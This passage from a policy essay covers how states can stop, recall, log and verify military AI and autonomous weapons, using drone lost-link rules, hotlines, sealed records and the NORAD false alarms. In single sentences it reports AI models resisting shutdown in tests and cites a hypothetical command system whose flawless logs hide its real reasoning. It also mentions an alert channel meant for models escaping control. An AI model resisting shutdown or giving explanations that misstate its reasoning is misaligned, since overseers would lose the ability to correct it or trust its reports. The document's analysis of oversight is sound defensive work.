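If the drones have to turn back when they lose contact, Estmar can defeat the attack and save the radars with one jammer, and it can do so again the next day. Jamming is routine in modern war. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and regarded Russian electronic warfare as a major cause.

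If the drones are allowed to continue, they may destroy the radars. But suppose the two governments agree on a ceasefire five minutes after the jamming starts. Norvia's duty commander sends a recall, but no drone receives it, and the drones can attack for another 20 minutes. Estmar then sees Norvia break the ceasefire minutes after accepting it.

The drones also have to distinguish jamming from ordinary interference. Suppose headquarters sends each drone a coded message every ten seconds, and interference blocks one message in five at random. The table shows how often a 40-minute flight would produce a false alarm if the drone treated the link as lost after a given number of missed messages in a row.

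| Missed messages in a row | Waiting time | False alarm in one drone | False alarm in at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 seconds | 79% | Almost certain |
| 6 | 60 seconds | 1.2% | 21% |
| 9 | 90 seconds | 0.01% | 0.2% |

A longer wait prevents false alarms, but nobody can stop the drone while it waits, and at 150 kilometres per hour it covers 2.5 kilometres a minute. Real interference comes in bursts, so the actual false-alarm rates would probably be higher.

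As a compromise between stopping and continuing, Norvia could let each drone that loses contact attack for another five minutes, and only targets that an officer had already approved. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 similarly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from selecting new targets after losing communications. The policy section of the 2023 version does not repeat this rule. A five-minute limit would shorten the time in which nobody can stop the drones, but Estmar could still defeat the attack by jamming for longer.

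American nuclear bombers followed the stricter rule during the Cold War. On an alert, they flew towards the Soviet Union and turned back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. Jamming could have kept some of them from attacking, but the air force accepted this because a mistaken attack could have started a nuclear war. The same reasoning suits Norvia's patrols in the disputed strait before any fighting, when a needless return does little harm. In wartime, it is easier to justify letting them keep attacking approved targets for a short period after the link is lost. Norvia would have to choose the setting before launch, since nobody can change it once the link is gone.

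A link that is harder to jam partly avoids this dilemma. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, so the operator keeps the power to stop them. The cable limits their range and can snag. Other drones can relay the signal, but they are targets too. Having a drone return home when it loses its link is not always safe either. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, and an Iranian engineer said his side had jammed its link and then faked its navigation signals so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction.

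### When stopping makes things worse

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Test missiles carry explosive charges so that safety officers can destroy them if they go off course, but missiles on alert do not, so any check on their use has to come before launch. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed adding a remote destruct device to nuclear missiles in case of an accidental or unauthorised launch. The usual objection is that an enemy who stole the destruct code could destroy a whole retaliatory strike in flight.

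Switching off a defence exposes the people it protects. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles, was on standby. A year later the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in the same waters. A rule that made crews quicker to disable their defences might have prevented that disaster but made another like the Stark more likely.

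Staff can also come to depend on software that later has to be removed. Without Maven, the US Army's 20-person targeting cell could handle about 1 percent as many targets by the old methods, assuming output depends only on the number of staff. It might handle even fewer if its staff had never learned those methods. The White House memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly break its policies, but it implicitly accepts this problem by allowing exceptions of up to a year where operations need them.

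Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, which is a reason to put the off switch outside the software it stops.

### Stopping in stages

A staged shutdown turns off the most dangerous functions first and keeps the protective ones running until something can replace them. For Norvia's fleet, it could work as follows.

1. The duty commander forbids new attacks, and drones already in the air lock their weapons.
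2. The drones fly home while their cameras and collision avoidance keep running.
3. Crews take over missile defence where they can, or another ship covers them.
4. Technicians disconnect the software and keep a copy for investigators.
5. Headquarters accounts for every drone and treats any that has not answered as still active.

Because the sequence takes time, it suits a faulty system better than one controlled by an intruder, who could use the delay to attack. The commander therefore also needs a way to cut everything at once and accept the resulting exposure.

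Manual fallback means people do the system's work themselves, usually more slowly. A targeting cell can return to maps and telephones if its commander accepts far fewer targets. A ship's crew cannot aim by hand at several missiles arriving at once, so its fallback has to be another ship's defences or a course out of range. The Senate draft's requirement for manual control would therefore help a drone patrol more than a frigate under attack.

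Rehearsals test whether procedures for stopping or recalling a system work. A headquarters could switch off its targeting software without warning during an exercise and measure how long the staff take to produce a usable target without it. A drone unit could order a recall under real jamming and count the drones that fail to return. Even 30 successful recalls in a row would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 10 percent.

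The directive requires realistic testing against an adversary's countermeasures but, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, has no specific testing protocols for AI. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these systems work as expected in realistic conditions. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

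## Hotlines and incident notices between rival states

A state that stops a faulty system still needs to explain the system's behaviour to the rival that saw it. If Norvia's drones keep attacking for 20 minutes after a ceasefire, Estmar's government has to judge whether Norvia broke its word or lost radio contact with the drones, and it will judge partly by what Norvia tells it. In AsiaOne's report on the Sisson and Jiang proposals, American and Chinese experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing could have only minutes to make such a judgement.

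### What a notice has to contain

The sender of an incident notice has to identify the event, state whether anyone ordered it, report what has stopped, and give the other side some reason to believe all this. The table shows what Norvia might send about the patrol boat that came too close to an Estmari frigate.

| Content | Norvia's notice | What Estmar can check |
|---|---|---|
| The event | One armed, uncrewed boat came within 1.9 nautical miles of your frigate at 02:14 | Time and distance, on its own radar |
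| Whether anyone ordered it | Nobody did; the boat swerved around a trawler | That there was a trawler |
| What has stopped | Its weapons are locked and its engines are idling | The engines, but not the weapons |
| A reason to believe it | The boat will turn north at 02:20, and our other boats will return to port | All of it, within the hour |

Estmar cares most about whether someone gave an order, but it has almost no way to check. Norvia itself may not know the cause in the first minutes. Reporting that nobody ordered the approach and that an inquiry has begun is safer than blaming the software and having to correct the story later.

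On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan, which like India has nuclear weapons, and crashed without hurting anyone. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it. On 11 March India acknowledged the launch and blamed a technical malfunction. That August its air force dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan's restraint probably owed more to what it could see, a single missile with no warhead, than to anything India told it.

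### Why "it was the machine" is cheap to say

An attacker who wants to delay the response will also claim an accident. The claim costs nothing in either case, so the listener learns very little from it. How much a signal should change the listener's mind depends on how much likelier it is after an accident than during an attack:

odds of an accident afterwards = odds before × (chance of the signal after an accident / chance of the signal during an attack)

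Suppose Estmar thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. If Norvia would claim an accident either way, its claim should not change that estimate. But suppose Norvia recalls all its armed boats to port, which it would do after nine accidents in ten but during only one attack in ten, because an attacker needs the boats at sea. The chance of an accident then rises to 90 percent. If Estmar had started by thinking an attack four times as likely as an accident, as it might in a crisis, the same recall would raise the chance of an accident from 20 percent to only about 69 percent.

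The recall is credible because an attacker would lose more by it than an innocent party would. If Norvia gains *B* from being believed, a stand-down distinguishes an accident from an attack when Norvia would lose less than *B* by standing down after an accident and more than *B* by standing down during an attack. Turning away and returning to port meet this condition in peacetime. A software lock on the weapons does not, because Estmar cannot see it and Norvia can undo it in a second.

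Norvia could still mislead Estmar with a visible stand-down by bringing its boats home while it prepares missiles elsewhere, so the forces that stand down have to be ones it would need for an attack. Standing down also leaves an innocent Norvia weaker if Estmar was looking for an excuse to strike. Norvia could reduce its own incentive to lie by promising to withdraw and pay for any damage whether an officer or a program was at fault, because it would then gain much less from blaming the program.

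### Four Cold War arrangements

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet diplomats in Washington sent their telegrams by a Western Union messenger. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August.

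The Washington–Moscow hotline used teleprinters, not the red telephone of legend. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated, which avoided misheard words and gave leaders time to consult. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Operators tested it every hour, often by sending passages of literature.

On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that aircraft from an American carrier were flying towards the ship with orders only to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet, so Moscow did not have to rely on Johnson's word alone.

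A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to try to make the weapon harmless. It also required notice if either side's warning system detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. Ruhl wants an equivalent for AI, with advance notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems.

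The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set general duties for the US and Soviet navies and provided for a yearly review. Captains used agreed signals to tell nearby ships what they were about to do. As a rule, each navy gave three to five days' notice of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés handled complaints, so naval officers could settle a near miss before it reached heads of government.

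Duty staff at the nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, work around the clock and exchange standard forms giving routine notice of missile tests and movements. Under New START alone, the two countries had sent more than 25,000 notices by early 2023, when Russia suspended its participation. In 2013 they agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents as well, and in October 2016 the Obama administration reportedly used that channel to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The message got through, but there is little sign that it changed Russian policy.

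A notice can also get lost inside the government that receives it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after informing Russia, but the information never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, apparently for the first time in a real alert. Historians disagree about how close Russia came to a launch.

Nobody can measure how much these links have helped. Ruhl points out that most crisis messages are secret and that history cannot be rerun without the hotline.

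### Rules of conduct for autonomous craft

In *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would do for autonomous ships and aircraft what the 1972 agreement did for crewed ones. They also suggested that armed forces mark autonomous craft and keep them out of certain areas. The National Security Commission on AI, an official American panel, recommended a similar agreement, and Ruhl reports that a later CNAS study developed the idea. He adds that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, has praised the 1972 agreement as a model for managing the rivalry with the United States.

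Because software needs specific rules instead of a general duty, Norvia and Estmar could, for example, adopt the following.

- An autonomous craft shows a light and sends a radio code that identify it as autonomous.
- It gives way to any crewed vessel within three miles, whoever has the right of way.
- It never points a weapon-guidance radar at the other side's ships.
- When it receives an agreed "back off" signal, it turns away and holds its distance for ten minutes.

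Software has an advantage here because a navy can change the behaviour of its whole fleet with one update instead of retraining hundreds of captains. But Estmar could exploit the rules by repeatedly sending the "back off" signal to clear the strait. The two sides could limit how often either may use the signal and suspend the rule once fighting starts, though they would then have to agree on when fighting has started.

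An agreement that every craft must turn away on request would also make incident notices more informative. A craft that ignored the signal would be either faulty or under different orders, and Estmar would know at once to ask which.

### The channel agreed in September 2026

US Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026, and the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out controls on chip exports and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. The two teams also discussed AI itself, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which may be why both governments called the November session the "next" exchange.

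Six days later the two governments announced the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the American text as referring to "SI incidents" and the Chinese text as referring to "AI incidents". The difference could affect the channel's scope, because "super intelligence" suggests the most advanced models, while "AI" would also cover the simple software that steers a patrol boat. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what the two sides would tell each other.

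In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* quotes him as referring to incidents involving a government's "SI models". By that description, the channel is mainly for incidents such as a model escaping its developer's control, and it might not cover a stray drone. Military incidents may get a separate arrangement. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

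The channel probably does not work yet. EconoTimes reports that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what should follow an alert. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, described it in late September as still a concept. No Chinese office had taken charge of answering it, and the two sides had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still gives November as the date of the next dialogue. No report has emerged of a separate session or of the channel opening, although the Shenzhen summit may have served as that dialogue.

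The channel has no means of enforcement or verification, so Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judges it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. This standard is fair but modest. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, asks for more in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listing which events to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. Stan reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which leaves little room for penalties.

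The false report about the Chinese ship shows another gap. A notice about a faulty system would not have helped, because the Americans who prepared to board the ship did not know it was faulty. They would have needed a way to ask China about the cargo before acting, and a reason to trust the answer. Huxiu notes that CNN disclosed the episode two days before the New York talks, though neither government has connected the two.

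### When nobody answers

China and the United States have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere. Ruhl cites the refusal as part of a history of ignoring such tools.

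China said the balloon was a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. Because American officials were sure it was built for spying, they also discounted the claim of an accident, though they later thought the wind might have diverted it.

Wei also lacked the rank to order anything on his own authority. In October 2022 he had left the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and which commands the Chinese armed forces. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* observes that the United States has long avoided suggesting that the defence minister is the right counterpart. A lower-ranking officer would need approval before speaking for China, and in a fast crisis that approval could arrive after the shooting. Some Chinese officials also suspect that hotlines mainly make it safer for American forces to operate close to China's coast.

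The same link has worked when leaders wanted it to. In autumn 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese army feared a surprise American attack. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, reportedly used the link to assure his counterpart that he would call him before any attack. Milley had days to offer that reassurance, but officials would have less time after a drone opened fire.

### Shortening the message

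Agreed forms most directly address the approval problem. Superiors could authorise a duty officer in advance to send and acknowledge a notice containing only facts, such as the time, place, system and what has stopped. Explanations and apologies could come later, from the political level. The times below are rough assumptions, in minutes.

| Step | Message written from scratch | Agreed form |
|---|---|---|
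| Recognise that something is wrong | 3 | 3 |
| Write the message | 5 | 1 |
| Get approval to send it | 15 | 0 |
| Send and translate it | 6 | 1 |
| Reach someone who can order forces to hold fire | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 39 | 15 |

Even 15 minutes is far too long for two swarms at close range, so an incident notice helps there only if a circuit breaker has already paused the fighting. Fifteen minutes is short enough for a ship that is hours away or for an unexplained intrusion into a network.

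Two thirds of the remaining time passes inside the receiving government, and only practice can shorten it. The Cold War operators tested their equipment, but a better exercise would be to send a dummy notice at a random hour and measure how long it takes to reach someone with authority over the forces concerned. Both sides would have to take part, and Beijing could cancel the drills, as it suspended several military talks in August 2022. If the drills ran every month, a sudden refusal to answer would at least be noticeable.

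In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body to agree on definitions, share information about risks, set notification procedures and consult after each incident. They model it on the two countries' military maritime talks, which have lasted because they meet regularly and keep to a narrow subject. For physical military incidents, they would adapt the existing defence telephone link instead of building a new one. This seems sensible because officers are more likely to answer a line they already use.

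A hotline also has to keep working during the incident it is used to report. In the 1970s, Washington and Moscow added satellite circuits to their cable link so that a single break could not cut them off. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue for regular communication before it is needed, and their organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, is developing CATALINK, a communications system meant to keep working in a crisis. A link for AI incidents should not depend on networks that a runaway program might disable. It also needs codes that prove who sent each message, since a third party might forge a reassuring notice to cover its own attack.

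## Records, verification and independent review

A government that tells its rival "nobody ordered this" has to find out whether that is true. After Norvia's patrol boat strayed, outside reviewers read the boat's logs a month later and traced the cause to a mistake by the programmers. Without the logs, the mistake would have stayed in the software, and Norvia could not have confirmed its explanation.

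### What a log has to hold

A log should allow someone who was not involved to reconstruct what information the system received, what it proposed and what a person did in response. The table shows an invented example of one entry for a system that advises on targeting.

| Item | Example | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Satellite image from 3 May; target file last renewed 14 months ago | Whether the information was current |
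| Software version | Version 4.2, installed the previous night | Whether an update changed the system's behaviour |
| Recommendation | Strike, 91 percent confidence, sixth of 40 on the list | What the officer had to judge |
| Time displayed | 02:10:05 to 02:10:26 | How long anyone could have looked |
| Approval | The major on duty, using her own key | Who is responsible |
| Overrides | She removed the next target because of an ambulance in the yard | Where a person and the software disagreed |

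Records of overrides are especially valuable because reviewers can later check whether the person or the software was right. A force that records only the strikes it carried out loses this evidence.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require some of these records. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to keep records of target selection "data and logic" and give their controllers adequate monitoring data. The Pentagon would also have to record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository.

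A system's reasoning is harder to record than its data. A language model can explain its recommendation, but the explanation may not match how it arrived there. Fujimoto and Benz imagine an AI-enabled nuclear command system that displays flawless logs of secure confirmations from an ally while discounting them in its actual reasoning. The case is hypothetical, but it supports using separate software to record a model's inputs and outputs, preventing the model from editing that record, and having reviewers treat its explanations as claims to check.

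Logs also omit faults that nobody thought to record. Before June 1980, NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that warns of missile attacks, kept no record of false messages produced by its own computers. Its spokesmen thought these might occur two or three times a year. By contrast, NORAD could estimate how often its sensors raised false alarms. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 147 occasions in 18 months when officers conferred about the detection of a possible threat to North America.

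### Monitoring while the system runs

Software can analyse a log as it fills and alert a supervisor when something looks wrong. It can check for drift in what the system receives or proposes. If vehicles normally make up 10 percent of proposed targets, about 20 of a night's 200 proposals should be vehicles, give or take eight. Fifty would be a clear warning. The enemy may have moved its vehicles, or the previous night's update may have changed how the system classifies lorries. The software cannot identify the cause, but a person can do so before the next strike.

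Two signs of hurried approval are a short time between display and decision and a low rejection rate. If reviewers normally reject one proposal in 20, a careful reviewer has about a 0.6 percent chance (0.95^100) of approving 100 in a row, assuming the proposals are no better than usual. A supervisor who sees these signs could relieve the reviewer or slow the queue.

Reviewers who know about these measures can satisfy them without checking anything, by leaving files open longer and rejecting a few targets at random. A test with planted errors is harder to game. Airport X-ray systems insert images of fictional weapons into scans of real luggage to see whether the screener notices. A targeting cell could plant a known school among the proposed targets. If its reviewers caught 20 of 40 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably lie between 35 and 65 percent, which is far more informative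 than a record of how long they looked. A planted target could reach a pilot, so the software would have to withdraw it as soon as someone approved it.

### Why inspectors cannot see a software change

Norvia's own log helps Norvia, but Estmar wants to know for itself whether Norvian drones attack only when a person approves, and a peacetime inspection cannot settle this. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) explain that a drone that waits for a person's approval may already find, track and rank targets by itself, so making it fully autonomous "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

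Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, writes that armed forces would consider an inspection of their control software far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one and the inspectors found no violation, they could upload a different version the next day. A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easier to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and mounting points for missiles. But Altmann counts about 40 countries with armed drones and does not expect them to give up these weapons soon.

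Earlier treaties could rely on physical measurements, but no instrument can measure whether a drone needs permission to fire. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz recount that the inspectors did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

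The political conditions for verification are also poor. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Agreements can still work without inspectors, and Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. But armies lose little by giving up those weapons. They would have more reason to break a ban on drones that can attack without a radio link, because such drones may decide a battle.

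### Sealed records, opened later

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking what a drone did after it has been used, because nobody can verify in advance what it will do. Their treaty would require a person to select the target and order the attack every time an uncrewed weapon is used, and an international organisation would check compliance.

1. Norvia registers its armed drones. Inspectors make sure that each drone and each control station has a working "glass box", a recorder whose design is public.
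2. An operator selects a target and orders an attack. The operator and the responsible commander each have an identity code, possibly stored in a physical key without which the weapon does not work.
3. Norvia's own equipment records what the operator saw, the commands, both codes and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. Norvia keeps this record.
4. Software calculates a hash of the record, a short code that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it. The glass box stores the hash with the exact time.
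5. The control station sends the hash and time to the drone immediately after the attack. The drone's glass box stores them beside the time it fired and a hash of its own data. The order must come before the shot, and the arrival of the station's hash shows that the radio link was working.
6. Inspectors collect the hashes on regular visits, or Norvia sends them over a secure line.
7. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organisation asks for the record of a particular attack. It calculates the hash again and compares it with the one it holds.

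The organisation could review attacks chosen at random or those that prompt a complaint. Altmann suggests two grounds for suspicion: a reaction too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more groups than any plausible number of operators could direct. But complaints may be rare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of a suspected violator, but that no such inspection has taken place.

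Random checks can be made without an accusation, but they need a large sample to be reliable. If Norvia made 1,000 attacks and ten had no human order and no convincing record, opening 50 records at random would have about a 40 percent chance of exposing at least one of the ten. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the organisation would have to open about 260.

The scheme keeps Norvia's tactics and software secret during the fighting. Gubrud and Altmann expect that anyone who stole the organisation's database would find only "strings of gibberish". This is slightly optimistic, because the time stamps would show how many attacks Norvia made and when. The scheme should add little burden, since armed forces already record remote attacks routinely.

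A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the box sealed it, but not that the record was accurate. An operator who approves every target the software proposes would still produce complete and valid records. Gubrud and Altmann try to prevent such automatic approval by requiring commanders to have enough information to judge a target "without relying on machine assessment". That would rule out much of what Maven does, and a video of someone's hands cannot show whether that person met the requirement. Norvia could also keep some drones unregistered, or fabricate the video before the box seals it, and fabricating video is much easier now than it was in 2013.

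If jamming cuts a drone's link before it attacks a target an officer approved earlier, the drone cannot receive the hash from the control station, and its record would look like that of an autonomous attack. A treaty would have to ban such attacks or provide another way to document them. Drones that explode on impact destroy their own glass boxes, so Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station just before they strike. He accepts that researchers still have to study these weapons, automatic missile defences and possible methods of cheating.

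Altmann suggests that two rivals could use part of the scheme without a treaty by lodging hashes with an intermediary they both trust. After its boat strayed, Norvia could have lodged a hash of the boat's log within minutes and opened the log to reviewers later. Estmar would still have had to wait for an explanation, but it would have known that Norvia had not rewritten the log after lodging the hash.

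### Newer proposals

Researchers have since looked for ways to check AI systems while they run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes devices that would verify how AI chips in data centres are used, and considers extending them to the chips in some drones. It concedes that a state could stop the verification at any time and then break its commitments. The arrangement could still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other withdrew. That is plausible in peacetime, but a state about to attack would have little reason to keep the devices on.

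*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of checks for large-scale AI development and use. Although the paper is not about weapons, it reviews a technique that could help to investigate an incident, a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, which does not reveal the model. The proof took 803 seconds (more than 13 minutes) for one fairly small language model on a data-centre chip. That is fast enough for an investigation months after an incident, but too slow to check a drone's output before it fires.

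Nuclear arms control faces the same conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that would use cryptography to show that a state is following treaty rules without revealing sensitive details. Warheads are easier to verify than automated systems in one respect, because an update cannot turn a permitted warhead into a forbidden one.

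Fujimoto and Benz want states to agree on which parts of a military AI system a rival's inspectors may examine, such as its code, training data, logs and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They also propose monitoring the computing power used for military AI. They hypothesize that computing power tracks danger more closely in military systems than in AI generally, and leave others to test this. The hypothesis would not hold for simple patrol-boat steering software, which needs little computing power but could still start a fight.

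| Proposal | What it reveals | What it conceals | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed records | The number and times of attacks, and later some full records | Tactics during the fighting, and the software | That the operator really judged the target |
| Devices on chips | Whether a chip's use follows agreed rules | The model and its data | That the checks will continue tomorrow |
| Proof of a model's answer | Which model gave the answer | How the model works | That the answer was right or that anyone considered it |
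| Shared components and computing records | The parts both sides agree to show | Everything else | How the model will decide in a crisis |

The last gap is the most serious for AI advisers. Fujimoto and Benz write that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that cause catastrophic escalation. Until such a method exists, rivals can at best check what each other's people and machines have already done.

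### Review before use

A state can examine its own weapons much more closely than a rival can. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds more than 170 states. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

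Article 36 does not require a state to publish the result of a weapons review or let outsiders take part. Software is also harder to review than a rifle. Lawyers can assess a bullet's effect on the body just once, but the lawfulness of an autonomous weapon depends on how often it misidentifies people or objects, and in which surroundings. Lawyers need test data to judge this, and the data may no longer apply after an update. States also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare" that they must review.

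Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can use a system successfully in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. In 1983 Congress created an independent Pentagon office to oversee it, because the people who buy weapons have an interest in reporting that the weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The Pentagon later proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds, which would weaken it further. The military services would still run their own tests, but fewer outsiders could challenge the results.

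The Washington Post reported in March 2025 that the Pentagon was moving to close its civilian-harm policy office and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. These offices helped commands anticipate harm to civilians and learn from past strikes. Congress had established the centre by law, so the Pentagon could not abolish it on its own, but it could take away staff. Their work matters for AI because people who study real strikes can discover that software relied on an outdated map, an error that might not show up in range tests of how often it recognises a tank.

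Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review for certain autonomous weapons. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* sets out who has to agree.

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon.
2. The developers build and test it, and lawyers review it.
3. Before the forces may use it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, together with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

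The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this senior review, along with supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks. It also exempts supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles, so a drone that shoots at another drone to protect itself may not need the review.

The exemptions depend on definitions, so a dispute over wording can determine whether anyone examines a weapon. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions. The directive requires developers to retest software after changes to check that safety features still work, but this helps only if they recognise that a change matters.

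According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days if the deputy secretary waives the senior review. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and state how long it is expected to last. This requirement may not cover waivers from the Pentagon's monthly board for removing "blockers", because they might not count as waivers issued under the directive.

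Outsiders cannot tell how much the senior review has restrained anyone. Breaking Defense quoted a 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no weapon had met the criteria, or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the procedure. When President Trump ordered a quick update of the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up deployment and shortened testing.

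### The false alarms at NORAD

The best-documented reviews of failures in an automated military system followed a series of false missile warnings in 1979 and 1980. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and two other American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. Data from a software test had entered the live warning system. The Pentagon told reporters that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how it had happened.

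A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false missile alarms of 1980. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes three incidents.

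- **28 May.** The bomber command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. NORAD began a technical inquiry, and nobody put forces on alert.
- **3 June.** The screen showed two missiles, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted about half an hour.
- **6 June.** The false warnings returned. Engineers had installed a program to catch them, but it did not work in time, and the crews started their engines again.

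Officers realised within minutes that the warnings were false. Their screens also showed data directly from the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. The numbers in the warnings did not fit the pattern of an attack, and they differed between command posts. NORAD saw nothing wrong because it had no display of the messages it was sending.

Brown told Carter that several inquiries were under way, and more followed. The table lists some of the investigators by how close they were to the system.

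| Investigator | Connection to the system | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD | Operated it | Ran it in the same configuration until the error recurred |
| Honeywell | Supplied its main computers | Audited its own equipment |
| Ford Aerospace | Supplied part of the communications system | Identified the chip as the cause and ruled out tarnish on its pins |
| Air Force inspector general | Belonged to the service that bought it | Judged the purchase unsuccessful |
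| Hart and Goldwater | Senators, outside the chain of command | Examined the alerts, the division of responsibility and the purchasing rules |
| GAO | Audit office of Congress | Examined the management of the whole programme |

After the November alarm, NORAD built a separate test centre for $16 million so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system. After June, it replaced the line-test message with one that had no field for the number of missiles, installed a display of outgoing messages and added software to check each message against the original data. The bomber command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft.

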